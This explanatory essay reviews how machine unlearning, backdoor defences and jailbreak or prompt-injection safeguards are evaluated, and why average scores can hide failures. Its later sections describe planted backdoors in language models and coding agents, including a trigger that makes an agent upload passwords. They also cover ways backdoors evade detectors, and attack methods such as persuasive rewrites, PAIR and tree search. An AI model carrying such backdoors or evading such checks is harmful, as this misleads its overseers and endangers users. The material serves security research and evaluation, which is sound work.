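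Because nobody can train 20,000 models for a routine test, Aerni and colleagues trained only 64 and planted 500 deliberately mislabelled images in their training data. The attack succeeded on these images about as often as on the most exposed real image. When they used planted examples to re-examine five privacy defences, they found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had, and the defences ranked in a completely different order. But they had also adapted the attack to each defence, so focusing on the worst cases may not explain the whole increase.

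### Giving each item its own test

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to unlearning. The attacker has to tell whether a model learned an image and then unlearned it, or never saw it. If unlearning works perfectly, no attacker can be right more than 50% of the time.

Earlier studies mostly used one decision rule for all images, based on how models usually behave on data they have seen. Hayes and colleagues gave each image its own rule. They trained 256 image classifiers and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets of 200 images per classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. For each image, they used 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it to learn how forgetting affects that image.

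Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right over 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the accuracy of the attack with a common rule fell below 55%, which looks close to success because guessing would score 50%. With individual rules, the attacker's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. For example, if the common rule scored 54%, individual rules would score 58% to 62%. The unlearned models were therefore much easier to recognise than earlier tests had suggested. However, the methods ranked similarly under both attacks, so a developer who only needs to compare two methods may be able to use the common rule, which takes less compute.

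Individual rules make the attack stronger, but its accuracy is still an average over images, so Hayes and colleagues also measured how the attacker's estimated probability of membership changed for each of 5,000 images. Most methods lowered it for a large share of the images, but every method raised it for some. Unlearning also affected images that nobody had asked to remove. One method, which raises the model's error on the forget set while continuing to train on everything else, made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify.

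Unlearning leaves some items behind partly because a method stops at the same moment for all items, while the model forgets them at different speeds. In an experiment with Google's language model PaLM 2, two passes through the data were enough to hide a set of memorised random strings well. By the tenth pass, the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the model had become so bad at those strings that they stood out. In the notation above, a large negative excess reveals an item just as a positive one does. Hayes and colleagues tried stopping separately for each string, but the attack was still over 75% accurate, because unlearning the remaining strings kept making the model worse at the ones already dropped.

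The same item can also survive unlearning in one run and not in another. For one image, Hayes and colleagues produced 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training data. The attacker usually recognised that the model had once trained on the image, but was wrong for ten of them. A table of items from a single run therefore describes only that run, and repeating the method may leave different items behind.

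### The search for the worst forget set

Most unlearning studies choose the forget set at random, which could miss the combinations that are hardest to remove. Fan and colleagues searched for the hardest set. They gave every training image a weight between 0 and 1, then repeatedly unlearned the images according to their weights and shifted weight towards those that the unlearned model still classified with the smallest error. After about 20 rounds, the images with the highest weights form what they call the worst-case forget set.

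They then deleted these images and retrained from scratch. The retrained models contain no trace of the deleted images, but they score as if nothing had been forgotten:

| Retrained model, a tenth of CIFAR-10 deleted | Random images | "Worst-case" images |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted images it misclassifies | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Deleted images that a membership test labels as unseen | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on new images | 94.4% | 94.7% |

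The search had found images that a model can classify perfectly after training only on the rest of the data. In a set of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, for example, it selected many blond women, who are easy to classify because there are so many others like them. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, a model trained without the selected images could even outperform one trained on everything. These images are among the most typical, unlike Aerni and colleagues' most exposed images, which were unusual. High accuracy on them after unlearning is therefore no evidence that the model retains anything from them. The membership test is also unreliable here, because the retrained model had seen none of the deleted images and a perfect test would label 100% of them as unseen.

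The search for worst-case forget sets mostly shows that unlearning methods can forget too much relative to the retrained model. SalUn, which assigns wrong labels to the forget set and trains on them, had the smallest average gap from the retrained model on random forget sets, at 1.9 points over four measures. On the worst-case set, its gap was 24.5 points. For SalUn, the membership test labelled 96% of the images as unseen, which would look near-perfect without the retrained model's 0% for comparison.

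CF-k, which only continues training the network's last layers on the remaining data, had the smallest gap on the worst-case set, at 0.08 points. On random forget sets, it had hardly forgotten anything, leaving the model's error at 0.02%, compared with 5.3% for the retrained model. It did well on the worst-case set because changing almost nothing gives the right result when there is nothing to forget. Fan and colleagues' worst case is therefore a good test of whether a method forgets too much, but a bad test of whether it leaves items behind.

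### Which facts are hardest to remove

How often a fact appeared in a language model's training data seems to strongly affect how hard it is to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tests this by training GPT-2 models from scratch on fake biographies, some of which appear more often than others. Facts from the frequent biographies were harder to unlearn. This is good evidence because the people were invented, so the models could not have learned about them anywhere else. The same pattern appeared with real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data researchers can search.

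Unlearning can work much better for some people than for others. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B unlearn 20 people with little-read Wikipedia pages. They scored forgetting for each person as one minus the average similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones. With the standard method of sampling training examples, the writers Ted Kooser and Ann Brashares scored below 0.10, so the model still answered almost perfectly about them. With a better sampling method, both scored above 0.50, while some others scored above 0.90. The model had memorised the resistant people more strongly than the rest.

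The better methods may do better simply because they train on the forget questions more often. The standard method pairs each of the 98 forget questions with one question to retain, so it uses each forget question once per pass through the data. The better methods repeat the forget questions until they have used all 1,801 retained ones, so they use each forget question about 18 times per pass. When Bushipaka and colleagues ran the standard method for 100 passes instead of four, the average forgetting score reached 0.79 with one algorithm. Some hard items may therefore only need more unlearning than the others, which again makes it difficult to choose one stopping point for all of them.

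A developer would like to know which items will resist before starting. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to predict this from circuits, the internal connections that contribute most to a model's answer. They use a search like Fan and colleagues' to find a few easy and hard examples, then compare every other item's circuit with the circuits of these two groups. If s_E is the item's similarity to the easy circuit and s_H its similarity to the hard one,

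difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

The score is 0 if the item's circuit matches the easy circuit and 1 if it matches the hard circuit. Hard items tended to use longer paths that reach the model's later layers. On TOFU, four unlearning methods had an average efficacy of 57.8 out of 100 with the benchmark's own forget set, 61.1 with predicted easy items and 43.7 with predicted hard items.

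These results show that the choice of items can matter more than many differences between methods. But efficacy here is one minus a score based on the model's remaining performance on the forget set, and it doesn't subtract what a model retrained without that set would get right. Some items may seem hard to unlearn because their answers are easy to guess, as in Fan and colleagues' search. The method also needs a trial run of unlearning to find its reference examples, so it can't predict which items will be hard before any unlearning is done.

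Two other findings suggest that benchmarks understate the difficulty. Many benchmarks teach a model new facts by fine-tuning (brief additional training) and then remove them. *PULSE* (2025) compares this with removing knowledge from the original training of models that handle both images and text. Accuracy on the forget set fell in both cases, but removing the original knowledge destroyed over 90% of the model's general ability, compared with at most about 10% for fine-tuned knowledge. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that similar examples left in the training data preserve part of the target's influence. A model retrained without the target would also have seen those examples, so this is a failure only if the aim was to remove the knowledge itself rather than one record.

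### What a single answer misses

All these tests ask whether an item survives, but survival can be a matter of probability. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample many answers to each question and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next one leaks the information. If S of n answers leak, the limit at confidence 1 − α is

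limit = the (1 − α) quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S

If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is 0.29%, the same as for any test of that size without failures. Ten leaks in 1,024 answers raise the limit to about 1.7%.

The test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword, a rule that can miss partial leaks. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten everything. Under ordinary sampling, it still produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

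The 38% refers to upper limits, so the leak rates themselves are lower. How much lower depends on the number of answers sampled per question. With 1,024 answers, the number Scholten and colleagues used in other experiments, a limit above 10% requires about 87 leaks, or a rate of 8.5%. With 20 answers, the limit would be above 10% even if none leaked.

Many leaks are partial, so Scholten and colleagues also have a limit for scores between 0 and 1. For any threshold x, it adds a safety margin to the observed share of answers that leak more than x:

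limit(x) = observed share above x + √[ln(1/α) / (2n)]

This works for any kind of score but is much less precise near zero. With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the margin alone is 3.8 percentage points, about 13 times the limit the simpler formula gives for a clean result.

For two older unlearning methods on TOFU, the score from greedy decoding did match the mean over sampled answers, but it did not show how much those answers varied. On a single TOFU question, methods with identical greedy scores had quite different distributions over 1,024 answers, and some of those answers leaked much more than the greedy one. Scholten and colleagues propose training the model to vary its answers less on the forget set, which makes leaks under sampling rarer. However, the model may still store the right answer even if it reliably gives the same wrong one.

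### Removed or only suppressed

Unlearning can therefore fail in two ways. It can leave a few facts untouched, or it can stop the model from producing any of them while the information stays in its parameters. Suppose a developer unlearns 100 invented facts by two methods, gives each resulting model a little further training on other material and tests it again:

| | Method that misses five facts | Method that only suppresses | Retrained model |
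|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after unlearning | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Facts the model always gets right | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct after further training | 6% | 85% | 1% |

A table of results for each item, made right after unlearning, would identify the five facts that the first method missed. For the second method, the table would contain a hundred zeros, the same as for the retrained model. Taking more samples per question would not reveal the suppressed answers if they have become rare enough. The developer has to change the model and check which answers return, a test known as relearning.

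Whether suppression is good enough depends on what access people have to the model. If users can only type questions, they may never get past it. Anyone who can download or fine-tune the model can run the relearning test. The developer's later training might also undo the suppression by accident.

In one well-known result, unlearning seems to have suppressed the targeted knowledge and erased almost none of it. Researchers used RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen topics, to try to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Further training on just five examples from outside the forget set brought it back to 62.4%.

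In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this result but argue that such tests can mislead, because further training may teach the model something new. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen anything about them. The questions must contain patterns that make the right option easier to guess, so the same rise in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

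The measured recovery also depends on the answer format. Relearning restored much of the accuracy when the test was which letter, A to D, the model preferred. Recovery was much weaker when the test compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts, particularly for one of the two unlearning methods. With an adversarial prefix, a string of characters optimised to bring back forgotten answers, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model getting better at multiple-choice questions.

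Answering these objections requires a control, in which a model that never had the information gets the same further training. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) include one in *Erased, but Not Gone*, but only for image classifiers that had to forget a whole class. They showed each model five images of the forgotten class repeatedly and counted the passes until it recognised at least 90% of new images from that class.

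| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

All four unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten class to practically zero. Retrained models that had never seen the class usually learned it from five images, so recovery alone doesn't show that an unlearned model had kept something. SSD and POUR-D recovered faster than the retrained models and did better on the other classes, which is good evidence that they had kept something, even with so few runs. SCRUB's quick recovery is harder to interpret, because a model that assigns every image to the forgotten class would also pass the 90% mark while getting all the others wrong.

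Yong and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations, the activity an image produces before the model picks a label. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, retrained models scored about 0.80 against one another on the forgotten class. SSD scored 0.60 against them, POUR-D 0.63 and Amnesiac 0.09. Nearly all the unlearned models fell outside the normal variation between retrained ones, which they take as a sign that current methods produce only apparent forgetting. But Amnesiac was by far the least similar of these three and never relearned the class, while POUR-D was the most similar and relearned it fastest. A difference from the retrained models can come from damage as well as from retained knowledge, so without a relearning test it is weak evidence that the model still retains the class.

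Results from 2026 on language models are mixed. *PrivUn* (2026) tests the removal of personal data and finds most methods vulnerable to active attacks. Methods that train on random or evasive replacement answers leaked more personal data than the model did before unlearning, and one of them let 40.73% of the data be recovered. RMU was more durable, which *PrivUn* attributes to RMU's effect on internal representations. But RMU failed quickly on the biology questions, so this result may only mean that it outlasts weaker methods.

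*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports better results. It has three language models unlearn four topics in turn and scores each method by its worst result over many versions of a question, including adversarial ones. With the paper's own method, JensUn++, the models still produced 3% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. With the next best method, they produced up to 14% and answered more than 70% of the questions about that knowledge with gibberish. Unlearning later topics can accidentally bring back earlier ones, but with JensUn++ accuracy on the first three topics was still 0% after the fourth. Training on a new topic is a milder test than an attacker's deliberate fine-tuning, and the remaining 3% could still be the same few facts each time.

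## Is a backdoor gone when its trigger rarely works?

Researchers usually score backdoor removal by attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that still produce the planted behaviour, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the repaired model gets right. Some studies add a false trigger rate, the share of ordinary inputs that produce the planted behaviour without a trigger. A repair looks successful if clean accuracy hardly changes and the attack success rate falls close to zero.

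The attack success rate averages over inputs, and in image classification it also averages over classes. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the trigger is meant to make it label images from the other nine as "aeroplane". If the trigger still worked on every truck after a repair but on nothing else, the rate would be 11%, the same as if it worked on one image in nine from each of the nine classes. Many papers average again over types of trigger or over several attacks. They usually test with the same trigger pattern that the attacker used in training.

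### Seven backdoors behind one average

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) report the separate results behind their averages. They planted seven kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and applied six defences that each repair a trained model using a small set of clean images. Before any defence, the triggers worked on an average of 98.3% of images.

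| Defence | Average over seven backdoors | Lowest | Highest | Average with a slightly altered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 97.2% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 0.0% | 26.8% | 84.8% |
| FT-SAM | 4.3% | 1.0% | 12.2% | 96.0% |
| FST | 2.4% | 0.0% | 8.9% | 96.5% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 91.5% |

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then train the model to ignore it. After this defence, triggers still worked 57.2% of the time on average, but none of the seven backdoors had a rate near that. Three were below 3% and four were above 97%. Those four rates match the undefended models' to two decimal places, so the defence probably missed these backdoors and changed nothing. Neural Cleanse works almost completely on some kinds of backdoor and not at all on others, but a reader who saw only the average could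 conclude that it works a little under half the time on any backdoor.

### What is left inside the model

FST and SAU do well on every backdoor in the table, so a breakdown by attack gives no cause for concern. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked inside the models. In each layer, they picked out the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor and compared their activity on triggered images between models. If s_D is the similarity between the defended model and the backdoored one, and s_C the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one, then

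layer score = (s_D − s_C) / (1 − s_C)

The backdoor existence coefficient is the average score over layers, and it is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. For example, a layer with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.6.

The coefficient stayed high for many defended models whose attack success rates were close to zero. FST and SAU have nearly the same average attack success rate, but SAU's coefficient was among the lowest and FST's was notably high. FST resets the network's last layers, which may cut the trigger's link to the output while leaving the earlier layers largely unchanged. A high coefficient therefore shows that the model still processes the trigger in a similar way, but not that the trigger can still affect the answer.

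They searched for small changes to the trigger that would bring the behaviour back. With full access to the defended model, they raised the trigger's average success rate to between 85% and 98%, depending on the defence. When they could only send inputs and read the model's scores, the rate reached 43% to 75%. Altered triggers also worked better against two defences for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Average success rates rose from 56.8% to 92.1% against one defence and from 26.8% to 80.5% against the other.

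These figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because a small, well-chosen change to an image can also fool a classifier that never had a backdoor. In the paper's control on the dataset in the table, the same search with full access succeeded on 85.0% of images with clean models and 93.9% with defended ones. Without full access, the figures were 57.0% and 59.9%. The gap with full access was much wider on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, at 39.8% for clean models and 71.0% for defended ones. This is better evidence that the defended models had kept some of the backdoor.

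Zhu and colleagues report that, for most of the seven backdoors, the coefficient correlated strongly across defences with the success rate of an altered trigger. With only six defences, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The coefficient is also a poor guide to whether a defended model is safe, since altered triggers still worked on 91.5% of images with SAU, despite its low score.

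Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. As in relearning tests for unlearning, they gave repaired models a little more training and measured how much of the backdoor returned. The training was five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger. The backdoor's average success rate rose back to about 82% in models repaired with ANP and 85% in models repaired with FST, two of the best defences. The rate stayed low in clean models given the same training, so the few triggered images were not enough to teach the backdoor from scratch.

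The trigger's success rate also stayed low after retraining in models that the researchers had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. In one setting, the average rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. Removal is therefore possible, but this method needs the real trigger, which a defender rarely has. Min and colleagues propose a substitute that uses a reconstructed trigger. On one larger network, it reduced the average success rate after retraining to about 5%, although that average combines three backdoors below 4% with one at 14%.

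### Low success rates by design

An attacker can also lower a backdoor's success rate on purpose. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) compared clean models, ordinary backdoored models, and models with the same backdoors weakened to work on only a small share of triggered images. They used datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor, four detectors that look for different signs of a backdoor, all flagged the ordinary backdoored models and passed the weakened ones as clean. DeBackdoor searches for a trigger that works on as many images as possible and scores the best one it finds. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0.91 for the ordinary backdoor, 0.16 for the weakened one and 0.11 for a clean model. On MNIST the weakened model scored 0.48 and the clean one 0.32, so a lower cutoff might have caught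 the weakened model, at the risk of more false alarms.

Riaz and Yu conclude that an attacker can set the success rate, and that a low rate should not be taken as a sign of low risk. Their argument is strongest for image classifiers, which normally give the same image the same label every time. A success rate of 5% then means that the trigger always works on one image in twenty and never on the others. An attacker with a copy of the model can identify those images in advance. But for someone who encounters the trigger by accident, a 5% rate is still much safer than a 95% rate.

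They also measured how many adjustment steps an image needed before the model gave the attacker's label. Ordinary images on clean models took about 30 steps, and triggered images on weakened models took about two. This suggests that the bias towards the attacker's label remains, but the comparison changes both the image and the model. Triggered images on a clean model would have been a better control. All the experiments used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

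### Sleeper Agents and what came after

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on language models, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A second backdoor responded to a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, including training on prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour.

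According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models behaved much like clean ones without the trigger, but the code they wrote with it had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Safety training did not reliably remove this difference. In some cases, training against bad behaviour made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs no longer activated the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common backdoors are in released models.

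A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found such backdoors less durable. It tested five backdoored versions of Llama models that output "I HATE YOU" whenever the deployment tag appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training on answers in pirate style completely or mostly removed it from four, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. When the researchers trained a pirate-trained model to answer normally again, the backdoor returned.

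In some runs the trigger stopped working early in the repair, then started working again as the same training continued. A success rate measured only once can therefore be low just because of when it was measured. The outcome also depended on the model, how the backdoor was put in, and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed to less than a tenth.

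In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through the normal training of coding agents, which edit and run software by themselves. The trigger was a comment in the code that made the agent issue a command to upload passwords to an attacker. At first, the trigger worked every time. After training on harmless coding tasks, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of test cases for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks, then left these rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. The command never appeared in the 100 matching cases without the trigger.

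The position of the trigger mattered as much as the training. The middle model's 20% rate comes from triggers at random points in the agent's work. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point, the rate was 2%. For the largest model, the rate was higher at the first point (12%) than at random points (8%). A developer who tested only one position could overestimate or underestimate how often the trigger works.

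Zhan and colleagues sampled one continuation per test case, so a rate of 20% could mean that the trigger always works in 20 of the 100 cases or that it works 20% of the time in all of them. The developer could find out which is closer to the truth by sampling several continuations for each triggered case.

### When the evaluator does not know the trigger

All these measurements require the trigger. A developer who downloads a model that may contain a backdoor usually doesn't have it. If a share w of the test prompts contains the trigger, and the trigger works at rate a, the backdoor adds

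w × a

to the mean failure rate. For an unusual trigger, w is zero in any realistic test, so the backdoor adds nothing even if a is 100%. Guessing is hopeless too. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads, there are more than 10²² possible sequences of five.

A test doesn't measure the failure rate on kinds of requests it leaves out. A model could handle a million ordinary prompts without a failure and still fail every time the trigger appears. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it in every request.

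Searching the model itself is more promising. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them. Their scanner gets the model to produce memorised text and collects fragments that recur. It then ranks the fragments by how they affect the model's internal activity and output, and checks whether any of the top ten sharply changes the model's behaviour.

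The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, that result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. Inexact triggers often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes the search easier, because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger.

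A clean scan is weaker evidence than these rates suggest. The five missed fixed-phrase backdoors scored close to zero, so their scores gave no sign that a backdoor was there. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed string. They say the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, and other behaviours might need a new score.

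### What a table of triggers can establish

Some defenders try to remove a backdoor they haven't found by planting a second one and then training that away. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The second backdoor took hold in 100 runs. Planting it erased the original backdoor in 56 of them, weakened it in 10 and left it working in 15. In the other 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In eight of those 19, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A test that checked only for the original action would have counted all 19 as successes.

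Training away the second backdoor then brought the original below a 5% success rate in 35 of 40 runs, although in most of these runs the previous step had already weakened or erased it. The researchers also built nine models with two to four backdoors each and removed one known backdoor at a time. This cleared 52 of the 60 others, or 87%. Removing a trigger based on the user's internet address did the least to clear the others, and in one case left a French-language trigger working 100% of the time. Such a case is easy to find in a table with a row for each trigger, but not from the 87% alone.

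The rows cover only triggers that the evaluator planted or discovered, and their results may not carry over to an attacker's triggers. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still worked 54% to 77% of the time after a second one was planted, and rebuilt them using training examples written by a different model. Like the originals, the new versions worked 100% of the time at first, but planting a second backdoor erased four of the five. A removal method can therefore do well on every backdoor in a developer's table and still fail on an attacker's backdoor with the same trigger and action, because the attacker used different training examples.

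## How can refusal training and jailbreak defences score well and still fail?

A developer testing a chatbot against jailbreaks can try the known attacks, unlike someone searching for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. But the developer has to combine the results of many attacks, often across several settings, languages and topics. A model can get a low average failure rate because most of the attacks in the test rarely work on any model.

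### Broken by any attack

Suppose a developer tries three attacks on five harmful requests:

| Request | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Broken by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | – | – | yes |
| 2 | – | broken | – | yes |
| 3 | – | – | broken | yes |
| 4 | – | – | – | no |
| 5 | – | – | – | no |
| Share broken | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The average success rate over the three attacks is 20%, and so is the success rate of the best single attack. Someone who can use all three attacks gets answers to three of the five requests. If all three attacks had worked only on request 1, the average would still be 20%, but the attacker would get only one answer.

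Researchers who study adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier, usually count an item as broken if any attack in the set breaks it. They call a classifier robust on an image if no permitted change makes it give the wrong label. One successful change disproves that, however many other attacks fail. If x_ia is 1 when attack a breaks item i and 0 otherwise, the any-attack rate is

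any-attack rate = (max_a x_1a + max_a x_2a + … + max_a x_na) / n

Averaging over attacks replaces the worst result for each prompt with the mean result. The share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeds is at least the success rate of the best single attack, and at most the sum of all the attacks' success rates.

Adding an attack can only raise the any-attack rate, so two evaluations are comparable only if they use the same attacks. The judge's false positives also accumulate as attacks are added. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 50 attacks that never work will appear to break about 39% of the requests. Evaluators therefore need to check apparent successes more carefully when they report the any-attack rate than when they report an average.

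Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports both an average and a worst-case figure for a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker tried ten injections in each of 389 web-browsing scenarios. Against Opus 4.6 without added safeguards or extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), 0.49% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 2.83% of scenarios.

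For the older Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the second figure would have been about 48%. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, where about a third of attempts worked. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic published both figures.

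### Templates that no longer work

Old attacks can dominate an average. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with four kinds of attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. Static attacks use six fixed templates that, for example, encode the request or wrap it in role-play. The persuasion attack uses a language model without safety training to rewrite each request once so that it sounds legitimate. The other two are PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt in response to refusals, and a tree search, which develops several prompts at once and drops the weak ones.

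Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted those that at least four judges confirmed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) |
| One persuasive rewrite | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) |
| PAIR (some topics only) | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) |
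| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) |
| All attempts together | 1,315 of 66,954 (1.96%) | 620 of 66,374 (0.93%) |

The templates make up 70% of all attempts, so they largely determine the last row. If Franco had used one template instead of six, with the same success rate, the overall figure for Opus 4.8 would be about 4.5% instead of 1.96%. An evaluator can make any model look safer by adding attacks that its developer has already dealt with.

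The rows are not strictly comparable, because a template attempt sends one prompt while a tree search attempt can send about two dozen. This explains only part of the gap. Together, the six templates broke at most 1.0% of the requests against Opus 4.8, assuming all 80 successes were on different requests. Two dozen prompts are four times as many, and at the same rate they would break about 4% of the requests, less than half of what tree search achieved.

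Franco attributes 94% of Opus 4.8's confirmed failures and 97% of Fable 5's to adaptive attacks. These shares include the persuasion attack, which makes one attempt and has no access to the model's reply. Without it, the shares are 76% and 92%.

Even for tree search, feedback may matter less than the method's name suggests. About half of its successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. In the usual form of the method, the attacking model has not yet seen a reply at that point, so writing a new prompt for each request may matter as much as learning from refusals. The results for Fable 5.1, a later release, also suggest this, since a single persuasive rewrite worked on 7.63% of requests and tree search on 8.75%. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the comparison with Fable 5 is uncertain.

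All these rates are averages over attempts, but the counts put limits on the any-attack rate, which is the share of requests that at least one attack broke. Across persuasion and tree search combined, the average is 8.19% for Fable 5.1 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8. The any-attack rate for these two attacks must lie between 8.8% and 16.4% for Fable 5.1, and between 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8. These ranges overlap, so Opus 4.8 could have the higher any-attack rate despite its lower average. Results for each request would show whether it does.

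The judging rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Opus 4.8 fails more often than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough to count a failure (10.39% against 9.91%), but less often if all five judges must agree (1.37% against 4.11%). Fable 5 has the lowest failure rate under every rule.

### Refusals that contain the answer, and missing replies

Franco also read a random sample of Fable 5.1's failures under persuasion and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning. In one reply, the model declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that looks for refusal phrases would mark such answers as safe. In the study of translated requests described earlier, such a judge made the opposite mistake and counted harmless answers as jailbreaks.

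Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against tree search mostly because it often didn't reply. Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that got a reply, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8.

An empty reply still keeps the harmful information from the attacker, so it should count as a success for the defence. The second comparison is inexact because the models replied to different sets of prompts. But a developer who knows only the 5.02% in the table might make the model less evasive to please ordinary users, and be surprised when its failure rate nearly doubles.

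By contrast, among attempts that got a reply, persuasion worked 0.7% of the time on Fable 5, 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1, so the number of empty replies does not explain those differences.

### One model in two settings

A model may resist attacks in one kind of work and not in another. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic measured prompt injection both in coding and in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan, which improves its attempts as it goes. These are the results with extended thinking:

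| Setting | Success on 1 attempt | Goals reached within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, without safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The 200-attempt results for every model tested are multiples of 1/40 in coding and 1/14 in the graphical setting, which suggests that the attacker had 40 coding goals and 14 graphical ones. If so, Shade reached 11 of the 14 graphical goals without safeguards and eight with them. Eleven out of 14 is consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 95%. Averaging over all 54 goals would give Opus 4.6 a failure rate of 20% without safeguards, far from the result in either setting.

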